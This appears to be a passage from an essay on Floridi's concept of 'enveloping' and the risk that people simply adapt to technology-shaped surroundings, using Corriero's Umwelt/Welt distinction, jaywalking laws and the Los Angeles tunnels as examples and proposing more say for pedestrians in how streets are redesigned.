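Floridi had reservations about enveloping. In the 2011 article that explains the term, he warned that technologies might reshape people's physical and conceptual surroundings and leave them little choice but to adapt, because adapting may be "the best, or sometimes the only, way to make things work". He thought people who saw this happening could reject the worst changes, or knowingly accept some of them while waiting for a better design. He also thought designers could reduce the "anthropological costs" by anticipating the demands on people.

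In *The Place of Human Beings in the Infosphere*, the philosopher Emilio Carlo Corriero (2021) uses the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's distinction between an *Umwelt*, a fixed environment to which an animal must respond, and a *Welt*, a world open to change. People can step back from their surroundings and rebuild them. Corriero fears that very comfortable, all-enclosing surroundings could weaken this ability, until people react to what is around them and no longer notice that it could be different.

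Corriero is writing about digital life in general, but jaywalking is a good example of what he describes. Within about ten years, a restriction that many people had found outrageous became ordinary, and most Americans have never known a street without it. The example also suggests that a restriction can become ordinary in this way without intelligent machines.

One reply is that adapted surroundings can give people more freedom. Someone in a wheelchair can do more in a building without steps, even if the owner planned the floors for robots. Corriero finds a partial answer in Floridi's idea of "infraethics", a framework that supports responsible choices without making them for people. A visible speed limit would fit this framework because a driver can read it, obey it or campaign to change it. A hidden code that controlled the car directly would leave passengers with less to judge.

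In the Syndicate symposium, Massimo Durante notes that behaviour becomes easier to predict and compute when rules define every permitted move, as in chess. He asks what new means of control this might give to politics. Alessandro Blasimme, another contributor, takes up Floridi's question of whether people are the purpose of enveloping or just a means to it. Floridi replies that people can shape their future through better design.

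That reply leaves open who designs the surroundings. In Los Angeles, voters approved the school tunnels, but the car club proposed them and chose the first sites. A city that wanted to give pedestrians more say could let them help choose the streets for a trial, publish the effects on walking times as well as on the cars, and end the changes on a set date unless the council votes to keep them.
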